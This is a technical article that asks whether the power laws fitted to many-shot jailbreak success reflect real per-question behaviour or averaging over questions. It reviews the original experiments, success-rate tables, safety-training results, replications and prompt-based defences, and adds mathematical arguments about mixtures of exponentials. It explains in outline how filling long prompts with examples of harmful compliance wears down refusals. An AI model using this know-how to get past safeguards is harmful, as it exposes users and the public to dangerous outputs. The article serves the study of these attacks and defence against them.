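# Are power-law fits to in-context attack success real laws or averaging artifacts?

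## Background on shots, success measures and power laws

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the ability its name and much of its vocabulary. A shot is a worked example, a question with its answer, that comes before the target question. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 shots, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could take in at once. Performance generally rose with the number of shots, and on a simple word puzzle it rose more steeply for larger models.

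Prompts have since grown much longer. According to Anthropic's plain-language research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the usual limit at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, and a year later some models could take a million or more. In the paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that needs this extra room. The prompt holds up to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model becomes more likely to comply with one more. They reported that the attack's effectiveness "follows a power law, up to hundreds of shots". That curve is an average over many target questions. It may describe what happens on each question as shots accumulate, or it may appear only when researchers average questions that behave differently.

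### Items and measures

An item is one target question or task in a test set. An item curve shows success or loss on that item as the number of shots increases, and the aggregate curve is the average of many item curves. For example, if one item's loss falls from 4 to 2 to 1 while another's stays at 8, the aggregate loss falls from 6 to 5 to 4.5, which matches neither item's curve.

The attack success rate (ASR), one of two measures of success that recur in this literature, is the share of target questions that get a harmful response. If 50 questions out of 200 do, the ASR is 25%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals that an attacker reached and not individual attacks that worked. The ASR can also depend heavily on how responses are judged to be harmful. In *Concerns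 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one kind of attack at 96.0% with a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but at 2.7% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing each reply was.

The other measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular response. With natural logarithms, a response with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.7 and a response with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6, so lower means more likely. The NLL of a response is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens, so a long response can have a large NLL even when every token is quite predictable. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an NLL of 10.5.

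Anil and colleagues fitted their power laws to NLL because it registers changes that ASR misses. If the probability of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the NLL halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but a tester who samples 200 replies will most likely still see an ASR of zero. However, NLL is computed on one reply written in advance, while ASR counts any harmful reply, so the two may not change together.

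The order of averaging and taking logarithms also matters. Suppose the harmful reply has probability 0.5 on one item and 0.0001 on another. Their NLLs are 0.7 and 9.2, with a mean of about 5, but the negative logarithm of their average probability is 1.4. Anil and colleagues average the NLLs, so items with a very low probability of the harmful reply strongly affect the result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, take the negative logarithm of an average success rate, which a few easy items can quickly lower. Power laws have been found in both quantities, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

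### Power laws and exponentials

A falling power law has the form C·n^(−α), where n is the number of shots. Multiplying n by 10 always divides the value by 10^α. With α = 0.5, that factor is about 3.2, whether n goes from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. An exponential has the form C·e^(−rn), so each added shot cuts the value by a fixed factor. The table compares a power law with α = 0.5 and an exponential that loses 2% per shot, both starting at 10.

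| Shots | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.00000002 |

At 100 shots the two values are close. At 1,000 they differ by a factor of nearly twenty million.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), a psychology paper on how people get faster at a task, compares exponentials and power laws by the share of the remaining improvement that each trial achieves. This share is constant under an exponential, but under a power law it is inversely proportional to the number of trials so far. For the power law in the table, it is roughly 5% at the tenth shot and 0.5% at the hundredth.

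Researchers usually plot such curves on logarithmic axes, where 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of y = C·n^(−α) gives log y = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on these axes. The exponent α is the line's steepness, and C sets its intercept, the height at one shot. An exponential bends downward more and more sharply on the same axes, and is straight only when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is linear.

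The exponent and the intercept have very different effects on the number of shots needed. Bringing the curve down to a level L takes (C/L)^(1/α) shots. With C = 10 and α = 0.5, reaching a level of 1 takes 100 shots. Doubling C raises that to 400, while halving α instead raises it to 10,000. Anil and colleagues interpret the intercept as the likelihood of a successful attack with no shots. This is only loosely true, because the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

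Their fitted formula, C·n^(−α) + K, includes a floor K, a level that the curve approaches but never goes below. With K = 0 the plot is a straight line, and with a positive K it gradually flattens. Adding a floor of 1 to the power law in the table gives 11, 4.2, 2.0 and 1.3. The local exponent, meaning the slope over a short stretch, is 0.42 for the first tenfold step, 0.32 for the second and 0.18 for the third. Only a power law without a floor has the same local exponent everywhere. Fitting a straight line to the first stretch of this curve will therefore overestimate what later shots achieve.

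### Shots and attempts

So far the horizontal axis has shown shots, but many published curves show attempts instead. Shots accumulate inside one prompt, whereas attempts are independent tries at the same target question. Novikov (2026) writes in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that calling a learning curve exponential or power-law is meaningful "only with the argument explicitly specified", where the argument is the variable on the horizontal axis.

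If each attempt on an item succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where the chance rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, even though no single attempt has become more effective. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k because each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential pattern on individual items in data where the average over items follows a power law.

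No comparable formula exists for shots. Adding a fiftieth example changes the prompt, and the size of the effect on the model's answer has to be measured. An explanation that works for attempts may therefore fail for shots, or hold for a different reason.

Shots and attempts are easy to confuse because papers use "one-shot" for both. Brown and colleagues use it to mean one example in the prompt, while Chouldechova and colleagues use it to mean one sampled response. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to an attack that puts twenty worked examples in the prompt, because they draw a single response to each question.

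An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that average success can barely change while success rates on individual prompts change considerably. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. Average success on a single response stayed near 20% in almost all settings, but success in at least one of the 49 tries rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance of success on each try to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely for those prompts.

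### Three possible answers

One possibility is that every target question follows its own power law, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes, though some lines may be higher than others. If the questions share an exponent, their average is a power law with that same exponent, because n^(−α) is a common factor in the sum. The aggregate fit would then describe a process at work on each question. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) leans towards this view, since it takes power-law scaling with context size as an established observation and uses it to model how evidence from successive examples builds up.

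Alternatively, the law may hold reliably, but only for the average. It would then be a population law, a regularity that holds for an average over a given mix of items, whatever the individual items' curves look like. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (Altmann, 2024) describes a regularity of a whole population that the physicist Felix Auerbach noticed in the early twentieth century. The nth-largest German city had roughly 1/n of the largest city's population. Berlin, the largest, had 6.22 times the population of Dresden, which ranked sixth. This relation is a power law with an exponent of 1. Auerbach also found it in other countries, but it does not explain how an individual city such as Dresden grew.

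The shot curve could follow a power law even if no individual item's curve does. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), which derives a rival formula for the shot curve, counts the power law among formulas that "model average behaviour". On this view, a power law can be an averaging artifact and still describe the average reliably.

The remaining possibility is that the fit is an accident of the range of shots and the mix of items. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* warns that any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough region, and that for some distributions this region can span multiple orders of magnitude. The warning concerns frequency distributions, but it applies to any plot on logarithmic axes. Anthropic tested up to 256 shots, and the range from 1 to 256 spans about 2.4 orders of magnitude. In the example with a floor of 1, the local exponent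 is 0.44 between one and three shots and 0.40 between three and ten. Modest measurement noise would hide a bend this small. If the fit is an accident, longer prompts or a different set of questions would give another exponent or no straight line.

The shape of the aggregate curve cannot show which answer is right. Novikov derives the same power-law curve from three sources of variety, including differences between learners and in how often situations occur, and concludes that it is "practically impossible" to tell the mechanisms apart using empirical data. This is convincing for a single averaged curve, but less so when researchers also have the curves for individual items, because the first answer implies a definite shape for those curves.

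If every question follows the power law, a forecaster can measure attack success on one dangerous question at short prompts and extrapolate to longer ones. If only the average follows it, the forecast holds for a similar mix of questions but gives little guidance about any one of them. If the fit is an accident, there is no good reason to extrapolate.

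## What the many-shot experiments measured and fitted

The power-law claim comes from experiments by Anil and colleagues on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023 and are several generations behind those in use in late 2026. The researchers left out Google DeepMind's models because they could not get the log probabilities needed for the fit. Most of the experiments used only Claude 2.0.

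The experiments used three families of tasks. The personality tests used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the examples in the prompt gave the answers of someone with the trait. Only these tests compared all five models. The malicious use cases were four categories of requests for harmful help, for instance with weapons or disinformation. The insult tests paired ordinary questions with abusive replies. The samples were 2,000 questions per personality trait, 512 per malicious category and 568 for insults. A model without safety training wrote the malicious questions and their answers, so the items in a category are probably more alike than requests from real attackers would be.

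### Success rates

For the malicious use cases, Anil and colleagues counted how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful reply after 1 to 205 shots. Claude 2.0 also judged the replies, and its labels matched human labels in about 98% of 2,000 test cases. With fewer than 8 shots, under 1% of replies were harmful in every category.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
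|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, so each category probably had 256 target questions. If so, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Insults needed fewer shots, with a rate above 50% after around 8.

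Anil and colleagues plotted these success rates separately and did not fit the power law to them. The law describes the average NLL:

−E[log P(harmful response | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here E is the average, and P is the probability of one particular harmful response written in advance. This quantity is the attack's "effectiveness" that the paper's abstract describes as following a power law.

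The success rates behave differently. For the deceptive category in the table, the negative logarithm of the average success rate has a local exponent of 0.74 between 16 and 32 shots, 0.76 between 32 and 64, 0.58 between 64 and 128, and 1.57 in the last step. Sampling error explains some of the unevenness, but all four values are many times larger than the exponent of the NLL curve for the same category, which is below 0.1.

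### What the average contains

The published code for the NLL curve starts from a shuffled list of question-answer pairs and uses a run of consecutive pairs as one prompt. The model processes the prompt once, and the code records the NLL of every answer in it. The first answer has no examples before it, the second has one, and so on, so a single pass gives a value for every number of shots. The code then moves one place along the list and repeats the process, and finally averages the NLLs across prompts at each number of shots.

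This average is over target questions, because each prompt has a different question in any given position, and also over draws of examples. Each target question appears with only one set of preceding examples at each number of shots, so a low value may come from an easy question or from unusually effective examples.

The mix of targets also changes slightly along the curve. With 400 prompts of 64 pairs, for instance, the first and last positions share 337 of their 400 targets. Anil and colleagues accept this small bias to reduce noise. Their success rates do not have this bias because the final questions are the same at every prompt length.

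The code computes the values that make up each item curve. A given pair comes first in one prompt, second in the prompt that starts one place earlier, and so on. Each successive prompt keeps the examples that preceded the pair and adds one at the start, so the pair's item curve lies along a diagonal of the recorded values. But the function returns only the average of each column. Anyone with the full array could recover a curve for nearly every question, though each point would come from a single draw of examples.

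The code sums the NLL over the tokens in each answer, so the total for a long answer can change little even when the model's behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a harmful answer has 300 tokens, and only the first few decide whether the model complies or refuses. Those few have a combined NLL of 20 without examples and 1 with many examples, while the rest add 400 in both cases. The total falls by less than 5%, from 420 to 401, but the chance that the model begins to comply rises from about two in a billion to 37%.

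Because of this sum, even a single question's curve combines the curves of many tokens. Some tokens may become predictable after two or three shots and others only after a hundred, so a straight line for one question would be weaker evidence of a single process than it seems.

### How strong the evidence is on each task

The personality tests give the most impressive plots, with the NLL falling by several orders of magnitude. Each answer is only "yes" or "no", so there is no long tail of other tokens to obscure the change. A straight line over that much vertical range is hard to produce by accident. A thousandfold fall between 2 and 256 shots would correspond to an exponent of about 1.4.

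However, much of the line describes models that already misbehave nearly all the time. When a probability is close to 1, its NLL is almost equal to one minus that probability, so a fall in NLL from 0.1 to 0.001 means the chance of the harmless answer drops from about 10% to 0.1%. All five models gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time at the longest prompts. Anil and colleagues also write that the models enter a linear regime "with enough shots", so the straight line does not cover the whole curve. The early part, where a model goes from refusing to complying, matters most for risk.

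A few items with high NLL can also dominate the average at this stage. If 99% of items have an NLL of 0.001 and 1% have an NLL of 1, the mean is about 0.011, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 1%. The late slope may then mostly reflect how quickly the NLL of those few items falls.

The evidence from free-form harmful answers is much weaker. For the four malicious categories, the plotted axis spans only about 400 to 560 while the number of shots rises from 1 to 64. A curve that fell across that whole range with no floor would have an exponent of log(560/400) / log(64), or about 0.08, so the true exponents are at most about that large unless there is a floor.

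Over such a narrow range, very different formulas give similar values. A power law that falls from 560 to 400 passes through 473 at 8 shots, while a curve between the same endpoints that falls by a constant amount with each doubling of shots passes through 480, a difference of 1.5%. Telling the two apart would take very precise averages.

A floor makes the exponent uncertain. The curve 180·n^(−0.5) + 380 starts at 560 and reaches 402.5 at 64 shots, so it has almost the same endpoints with an exponent of 0.5. It bends more, reaching 444 at 8 shots, and good intermediate data could rule it out. But the argument then depends entirely on how straight the plot is, because curves with different exponents can fall by almost the same amount.

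Anil and colleagues note that the four categories have similar exponents despite their different content. One process could be working at the same speed on all of them. The exponents could also be similar because most of the NLL comes from the ordinary wording of long answers, which the examples affect in much the same way whatever the topic. Four lines with slopes between 0 and 0.08 will look nearly parallel whatever the cause. Success rates vary more visibly across these categories, from 39% to 73% at 205 shots.

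Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia and commonsense questions, using the base model behind Claude 2.0. They take this as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, and they support that view with a simplified attention model that produces a power law. The results make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to harmful content, but they can't show whether it holds for individual questions, because these curves are also averages.

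### When NLL and ASR disagree

Two sets of questions can have the same mean NLL but very different ASRs. If the harmful answer has probability 0.99 on half the questions and 0.0001 on the other half, the mean NLL is 4.6, and the ASR with one response per question is about 50%. If the harmful answer has probability 0.01 on every question, the mean NLL is the same, but the ASR is 1%.

The link between NLL and ASR is even weaker for long answers. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), so the model will practically never produce that exact text. Yet Claude 2.0 at 64 shots gave a harmful reply of some kind to between 14% and 37% of the questions, depending on the category. Forecasting ASR from a fitted NLL curve therefore requires further measurements.

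### The bounded and double laws

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues also fit a bounded power law, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which adds one parameter, n_c, to the plain power law. The curve is nearly flat at C + K when n is much smaller than n_c, and behaves like a plain power law when n is much larger. Unlike the plain law, it has a finite value at zero shots, so that value can represent the model's behaviour without examples.

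Without the floor, the local exponent of the bounded law is α·n/(n + n_c). With α = 1 and n_c = 10, this is 0.09 at one shot, 0.5 at ten and 0.95 at two hundred. The curve steepens as shots accumulate, which matches the observation that models reach the straight part only after enough examples. A line through the first few points would therefore underestimate later progress, whereas ignoring a floor would overestimate it.

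The bounded law fit the psychopathy results well even for small n, across several sizes of an older model family. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameter alone might explain the better fit. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* compares the plain and bounded laws with two rival formulas on seven Gemma and Llama models. Most of the differences in fit are not statistically significant, though that comparison uses raw probabilities instead of NLL.

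A further formula, the double scaling law, adds the size of the model, N, measured in parameters:

C_n(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term depends only on the number of shots. The second term replaces the floor K with a quantity that shrinks as models grow. This six-parameter law fitted two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), for models of up to 52 billion parameters. It did not hold for the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three datasets that measures misbehaviour.

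Anil and colleagues do not explain the failure, but a possible reason is that the formula's term for model size does not contain n. The formula therefore requires the gap in NLL between a small and a large model to stay the same at every number of shots, but the gap has to shrink if both models approach an NLL of zero. This problem does not arise on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, where the NLL stays well above zero.

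Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, which Anil and colleagues interpret as faster learning from examples. In the double law, however, the exponent for shots is the same for every model size. Both results can hold if the models have different floors. Suppose two models follow the curve 10·n^(−0.5) plus a floor, which is 10 for the small model and 1 for the large one. Between 1 and 100 shots, the small model goes from 20 to 11 and the large one from 11 to 2. Power laws fitted to these points have exponents of 0.13 and 0.37, although both models learn at the same speed. A larger fitted exponent therefore does not by itself show faster learning, though different floors may not explain the Claude 2.0 result, since the double law comes from other tasks and an older family of models.

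### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues used the fitted curves to judge defences. A higher intercept means an attack needs more shots, while an exponent of zero would make additional shots useless. They tracked both numbers during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample conversations, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its replies. The intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed.

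They then trained against the attack itself, fine-tuning a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to 10 harmful shots and testing it with up to 30. Again, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning with similar prompts, on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result. They found that a change in the model's effective temperature from reinforcement learning could explain only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

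One comparison suggests that the method can detect a change in slope. After enough fine-tuning, examples of harmless answers no longer made further harmless answers more likely, so the slope for harmless answers went to zero, while the slope for harmful answers did not.

Even so, a small change in slope would be easy to miss in these plots, where the NLL lies between roughly 250 and 330. If training added a constant 30 to a curve that falls from 300 to 250, the slope on logarithmic axes would drop by only a tenth. A constant shift like this would change the floor K, while a proportional shift would change C. Anil and colleagues report no significant change in K, but the two kinds of shift are difficult to separate over such a narrow range. An unchanged exponent is also compatible with more than one account of the item curves.

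A higher intercept can still be a substantial defence. With an exponent of 0.08 and no floor, raising C by 10% multiplies the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL by about 3.3, which may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. Anil and colleagues agree, but they expect the protection to fail as context windows grow or when attackers combine methods.

### Later replications

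Part of the original team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded more often on Claude 2.0 than the benchmark's other attacks did. This supports the claim that the attack works, but it does not test the power law.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model whose 8,192-token window had room for about 48 shots. They used 100 target questions from each of four datasets, three containing harmful requests and one containing insults. They found the same kind of power law as Anil and colleagues, though the replication is not fully independent because Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper. They averaged the NLL per token instead of summing it. This would move only the intercept if all answers had the same length, but with mixed lengths it gives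 long answers less weight.

In the insult results, ASR rose much more than NLL fell. The slope was only −0.013, which the paper's intercepts and end values imply is the change in log NLL per doubling of shots. Over 48 shots, NLL therefore fell by at most about 15%. Over the same range, the share of insulting replies rose from 2% with no shots to 42% with 4 and about 96% with 48.

Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, and others were normal conversations. The table shows how often two language-model judges found replies to the longest prompts inappropriate, with both figures where the judges differed.

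| Dataset | Inappropriate replies before | Inappropriate replies after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 44–46% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful2 | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | 21–22% | 4% | +0.002 |
| Insults | 96–97% | 0–3% | +0.001 |

On three datasets the downward slope disappeared, and on Harmful2 additional shots made the harmful answer less likely. Ackerman and Panickssery contrast this with the earlier finding that fine-tuning changes only the intercept.

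The two results may not conflict. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so a large part of their curve lay beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 65 shots for insults and 8 to 49 for Harmful1, and tested on at most 48. Their model may have learned to resist attacks of about the lengths it had seen. They acknowledge that the curve might turn downwards at longer lengths but think this unlikely, because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope into the hundreds of shots. That observation is weak support because it came from models without this kind of training. Differences in the models and in how results were averaged could also contribute to the discrepancy.

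The experiments also tested input sanitization, in which the host strips the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. On the insult dataset, the slope of the NLL curve stayed at −0.013, but inappropriate replies at 48 shots fell from about 96% to between 54% and 73%, depending on the judge. On Harmful1, the slope with sanitization was steeper, at −0.022, but only 1% of replies were inappropriate. A steeper NLL curve therefore does not always mean a more successful attack.

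Other defences add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues placed 20 examples of refusals before a 205-shot attack, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the attack reduced it to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a single safety example at the end of the prompt substantially reduces the success rate, both on open-weight models and on models available only through an online interface. It proposes that harmful examples gradually shift the model's internal representation of the target question away from a region associated with refusal, and that the safety example counteracts this shift. A lower success rate at a given length does not show which part of the curve has changed, because a higher intercept, a smaller exponent or a new floor could each cause it.

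Recent evidence suggests that context length itself, apart from the content of the shots, may cause part of the effect. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that attack success depended more on length than on the number or content of the examples, and *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates shift unpredictably as prompts grow. In the experiments behind the power law, shots and tokens increased together. If each shot has about the same length, a power law in shots is also a power law in tokens with the same exponent, so the fit cannot separate the effect of shot count from that of length.

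## How averaging different items can produce a power law

The average loss over many items can follow a power law even if each item's loss falls exponentially, provided some items improve much more slowly than others. The fast items soon have almost no loss left, so the average increasingly depends on the slower ones. Each item's loss falls by a constant percentage per shot, but the average falls by a smaller percentage with each additional shot, as it does under a power law.

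### The exact case

Suppose the loss on each item starts at 1 and falls as e^(−λn), where n is the number of shots and λ is the item's rate. With λ = 0.1, each shot removes about 10% of the remaining loss, and with λ = 0.001 about 0.1%. Suppose also that the rates vary across items according to a gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions for positive quantities. Its density is

p(λ) = n_c^α · λ^(α−1) · e^(−n_c·λ) / Γ(α)

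A smaller shape parameter α means more items have rates close to zero. The parameter n_c sets the scale, so doubling it halves every rate. (Statisticians call n_c the rate of the gamma distribution, which differs from an item's rate λ.) The constant Γ(α) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To get the average loss after n shots, multiply the loss at each rate by the density of that rate and integrate:

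∫ e^(−λn) · p(λ) dλ = (n_c^α / Γ(α)) · ∫ λ^(α−1) · e^(−(n_c + n)λ) dλ

The integral on the right is the one that fixes the constant of a gamma density, with n_c + n in place of n_c, so it equals Γ(α) / (n_c + n)^α. The Γ(α) cancels, which leaves

average loss = (n_c / (n_c + n))^α = (1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

This result is exact for every n, and psychologists have found the same effect in simulations and proofs about human learners.

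The calculation also shows why the average loss falls more slowly with each shot, even though each item's rate stays constant. The rates after n shots, weighted by the loss each item has left, again follow a gamma distribution, with n_c + n in place of n_c. Their mean is α/(n_c + n). With α = 0.5 and n_c = 10, the average loss falls by about 5% per shot at the start, 0.5% after 90 shots and 0.05% after 990.

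### One formula with two readings

The result is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fitted to shot data, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, without C and K. If items have different starting losses and floors, K is the average floor and C is the average starting height above it, provided that an item's height is unrelated to its rate. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* notes that Anil and colleagues offered theoretical support for the plain power law but not for the bounded one. A gamma mixture would provide support for the bounded one, but so would a single process that follows the formula on every item.

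Anil and colleagues interpret the exponent as the speed of in-context learning. In a mixture, however, α describes the make-up of the test set, mainly its share of very slow items, and a change in speed affects n_c instead. For example, if safety training halves the rate on every item, n_c doubles and α stays the same. When n is much larger than n_c, the curve is close to n_c^α · n^(−α), so with α = 0.5, doubling n_c raises the curve's values by 41% without changing its slope on logarithmic axes.

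Anil and colleagues found that the power law had a higher intercept and nearly the same exponent after safety training. If the power law comes from averaging over different questions, this could mean that the model learned more slowly on every question.

### Bernstein's theorem

Averaging exponential items can produce many other curves too. In 1928 Sergei Bernstein proved that every completely monotone curve is a mixture of exponentials. A curve is completely monotone if it is never negative, its slope is never positive, its second derivative is never negative, and the signs keep alternating for all higher derivatives. Informally, the curve falls fastest at first and then levels off smoothly.

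Power laws meet this condition. The successive derivatives of n^(−α) are −α·n^(−α−1), then α(α+1)·n^(−α−2), and so on with alternating signs. McLean (2016), in *Exponential Sum Approximations for t^(−β)*, starts from a formula that displays the mixture:

t^(−β) = (1/Γ(β)) · ∫ e^(−pt) · p^(β−1) dp

Here p is the rate of each exponential and p^(β−1) is its weight. The weights add up to infinity because a pure power law is infinite at t = 0, so they cannot be shares of a test set. We can avoid this by counting from the first shot. If m = n − 1 is the number of shots after the first, n^(−α) becomes (1 + m)^(−α), which is the gamma result with n_c = 1.

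A mixture of exponentials can also include a floor, because a constant is an exponential with a rate of zero. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* proposed a log-logistic curve as a close variant of the bounded law. For NLL, the curve is C/(1 + (n/n_c)^k) + K, which is a mixture of exponentials if k is at most 1. If k is larger, the curve starts out flat and then drops, which no mixture of exponentials can do.

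An aggregate power law therefore doesn't rule out a mixture, but it isn't evidence for one either, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable mixture exists mathematically whether or not the items behave that way. For repeated attempts, each item's curve is exponential because the attempts are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the share of items with very low success rates then sets the exponent of the power law. For shots, an exponential item curve is only an assumption.

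The aggregate curve also gives little information about the distribution of rates. Very different distributions give almost the same curve, although a complete and noiseless curve would in theory determine the distribution uniquely. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is (1 − e^(−n))/n, while a gamma distribution with α = 1 and n_c = 1 gives 1/(1 + n). These averages are 0.100 and 0.091 at 10 shots, and 0.0100 and 0.0099 at 100. At large n, the curve depends only on how common rates close to zero are.

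### A test set with three items

A real test set has a finite number of items, so one of them is the slowest. The table shows three items with rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Shots | Rate 1 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.424 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.000015 |

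A straight line through the averages at 10 and 100 shots on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.54 and predicts an average loss of about 0.035 at 1,000 shots. The true average is about 0.000015, more than 2,000 times lower. By 100 shots only the slowest item has appreciable loss left, so from there on the average is effectively a third of that item's exponential.

The gamma mixture avoids this collapse because it always contains still slower items. A finite sample from it would follow the power law for a while and then fall below it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports such a break for repeated attempts. On 400 harmful requests from the public set AdvBench, the measured curve for the small model Qwen-3B-Instruct followed the law for the whole population of prompts for roughly 100 attempts and then departed from it.

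### How much spread two decades require

The three-item average curves somewhat even before it collapses, since its local exponent rises from 0.25 in the first tenfold step to 0.54 in the second. The rates are spread widely enough, but the slow items make up too much of the set.

*Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* (Bochud and Challet, 2008) derives suitable weights for approximating a power law with a sum of exponentials, for use in finance, where such sums are easier to compute than power laws. Each exponential covers one part of the range. An exponential with rate λ has a local exponent of λn, so it matches the slope of a power law with exponent α at n = α/λ. Covering the range from 1 to 100 shots therefore takes rates from about α down to α/100. Slower exponentials need smaller weights, except that the slowest needs some extra weight because no slower exponential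 contributes to the sum at the end of the range.

Suppose every item's loss starts at 1.4 and decays exponentially with the number of shots n, at a rate of 0.5 for 70% of items, 0.05 for 18% and 0.005 for 12%. The average loss is 1.00 at one shot, 0.32 at ten and 0.10 at a hundred. Over that range, it stays within about 10% of n^(−0.5), the power law with α = 0.5. At 1,000 shots the average is 0.0011, about 1/28 of the power-law value.

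Adding more groups makes the line straighter or longer. McLean's error formula implies that if the exponent is 0.5 and the rates are spaced a factor of ten apart, continuing indefinitely in both directions, the mixture stays within about 4% of the power law everywhere. Bochud and Challet found that each extra exponential extends the range by a constant factor, and that five are best for covering a thousandfold range when the exponent is 1.15.

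Averaging can produce a long straight line without a finely tuned distribution, but only if the items vary a lot. With a hundredfold spread, a change that takes 5 shots on one question takes 500 on another. In a gamma distribution with α = 0.5, the middle 80% of items span a factor of about 170. The questions within each of Anil and colleagues' malicious categories may not vary that much.

However, those categories would need much less variety, because their NLL falls so little. A power law from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64 shots is hard to tell apart from

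385 + 105·e^(−0.3n) + 100·e^(−0.03n)

The two curves differ by less than 1.5% at every number of shots in that range, so two rates that differ by a factor of ten, plus a constant, are enough to approximate a power law there. The two rates could even belong to different tokens of the same answer.

On the personality tests, the lines are much steeper, and their ends would depend on very few questions. In a gamma mixture with α = 1.4 and n_c = 2, about 3 questions in 2,000 account for more than half of the loss left at 256 shots. The average at that point would typically vary by about 40% between samples of 2,000 questions, an error that is large but easy to overlook on an axis that covers several powers of ten.

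### The same argument for training data

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, made a similar argument about learning from training data, where error often falls as a power law in the number of training examples. His toy learner memorises. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, and the learner makes an error only on features it has not seen before. If feature i has frequency θ_i, the chance that it is still unseen after n examples is (1 − θ_i)^n, and the expected error is

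Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n

This is a sum of exponentials, with fast rates for common features and slow rates for rare ones. If all features are equally common, the error falls exponentially. But many kinds of data, including words in text, follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. If the frequency of the feature ranked i is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the error falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and with a = 0.1 it is 0.09. Hutter's simulations closely matched both values.

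He also tried the first 20,469 words of a real book. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at moderate n, but at larger n the error fell faster than the fit because a finite text contains a finite number of different words. The three-item average also falls faster than a power law at large n because it has a finite number of items.

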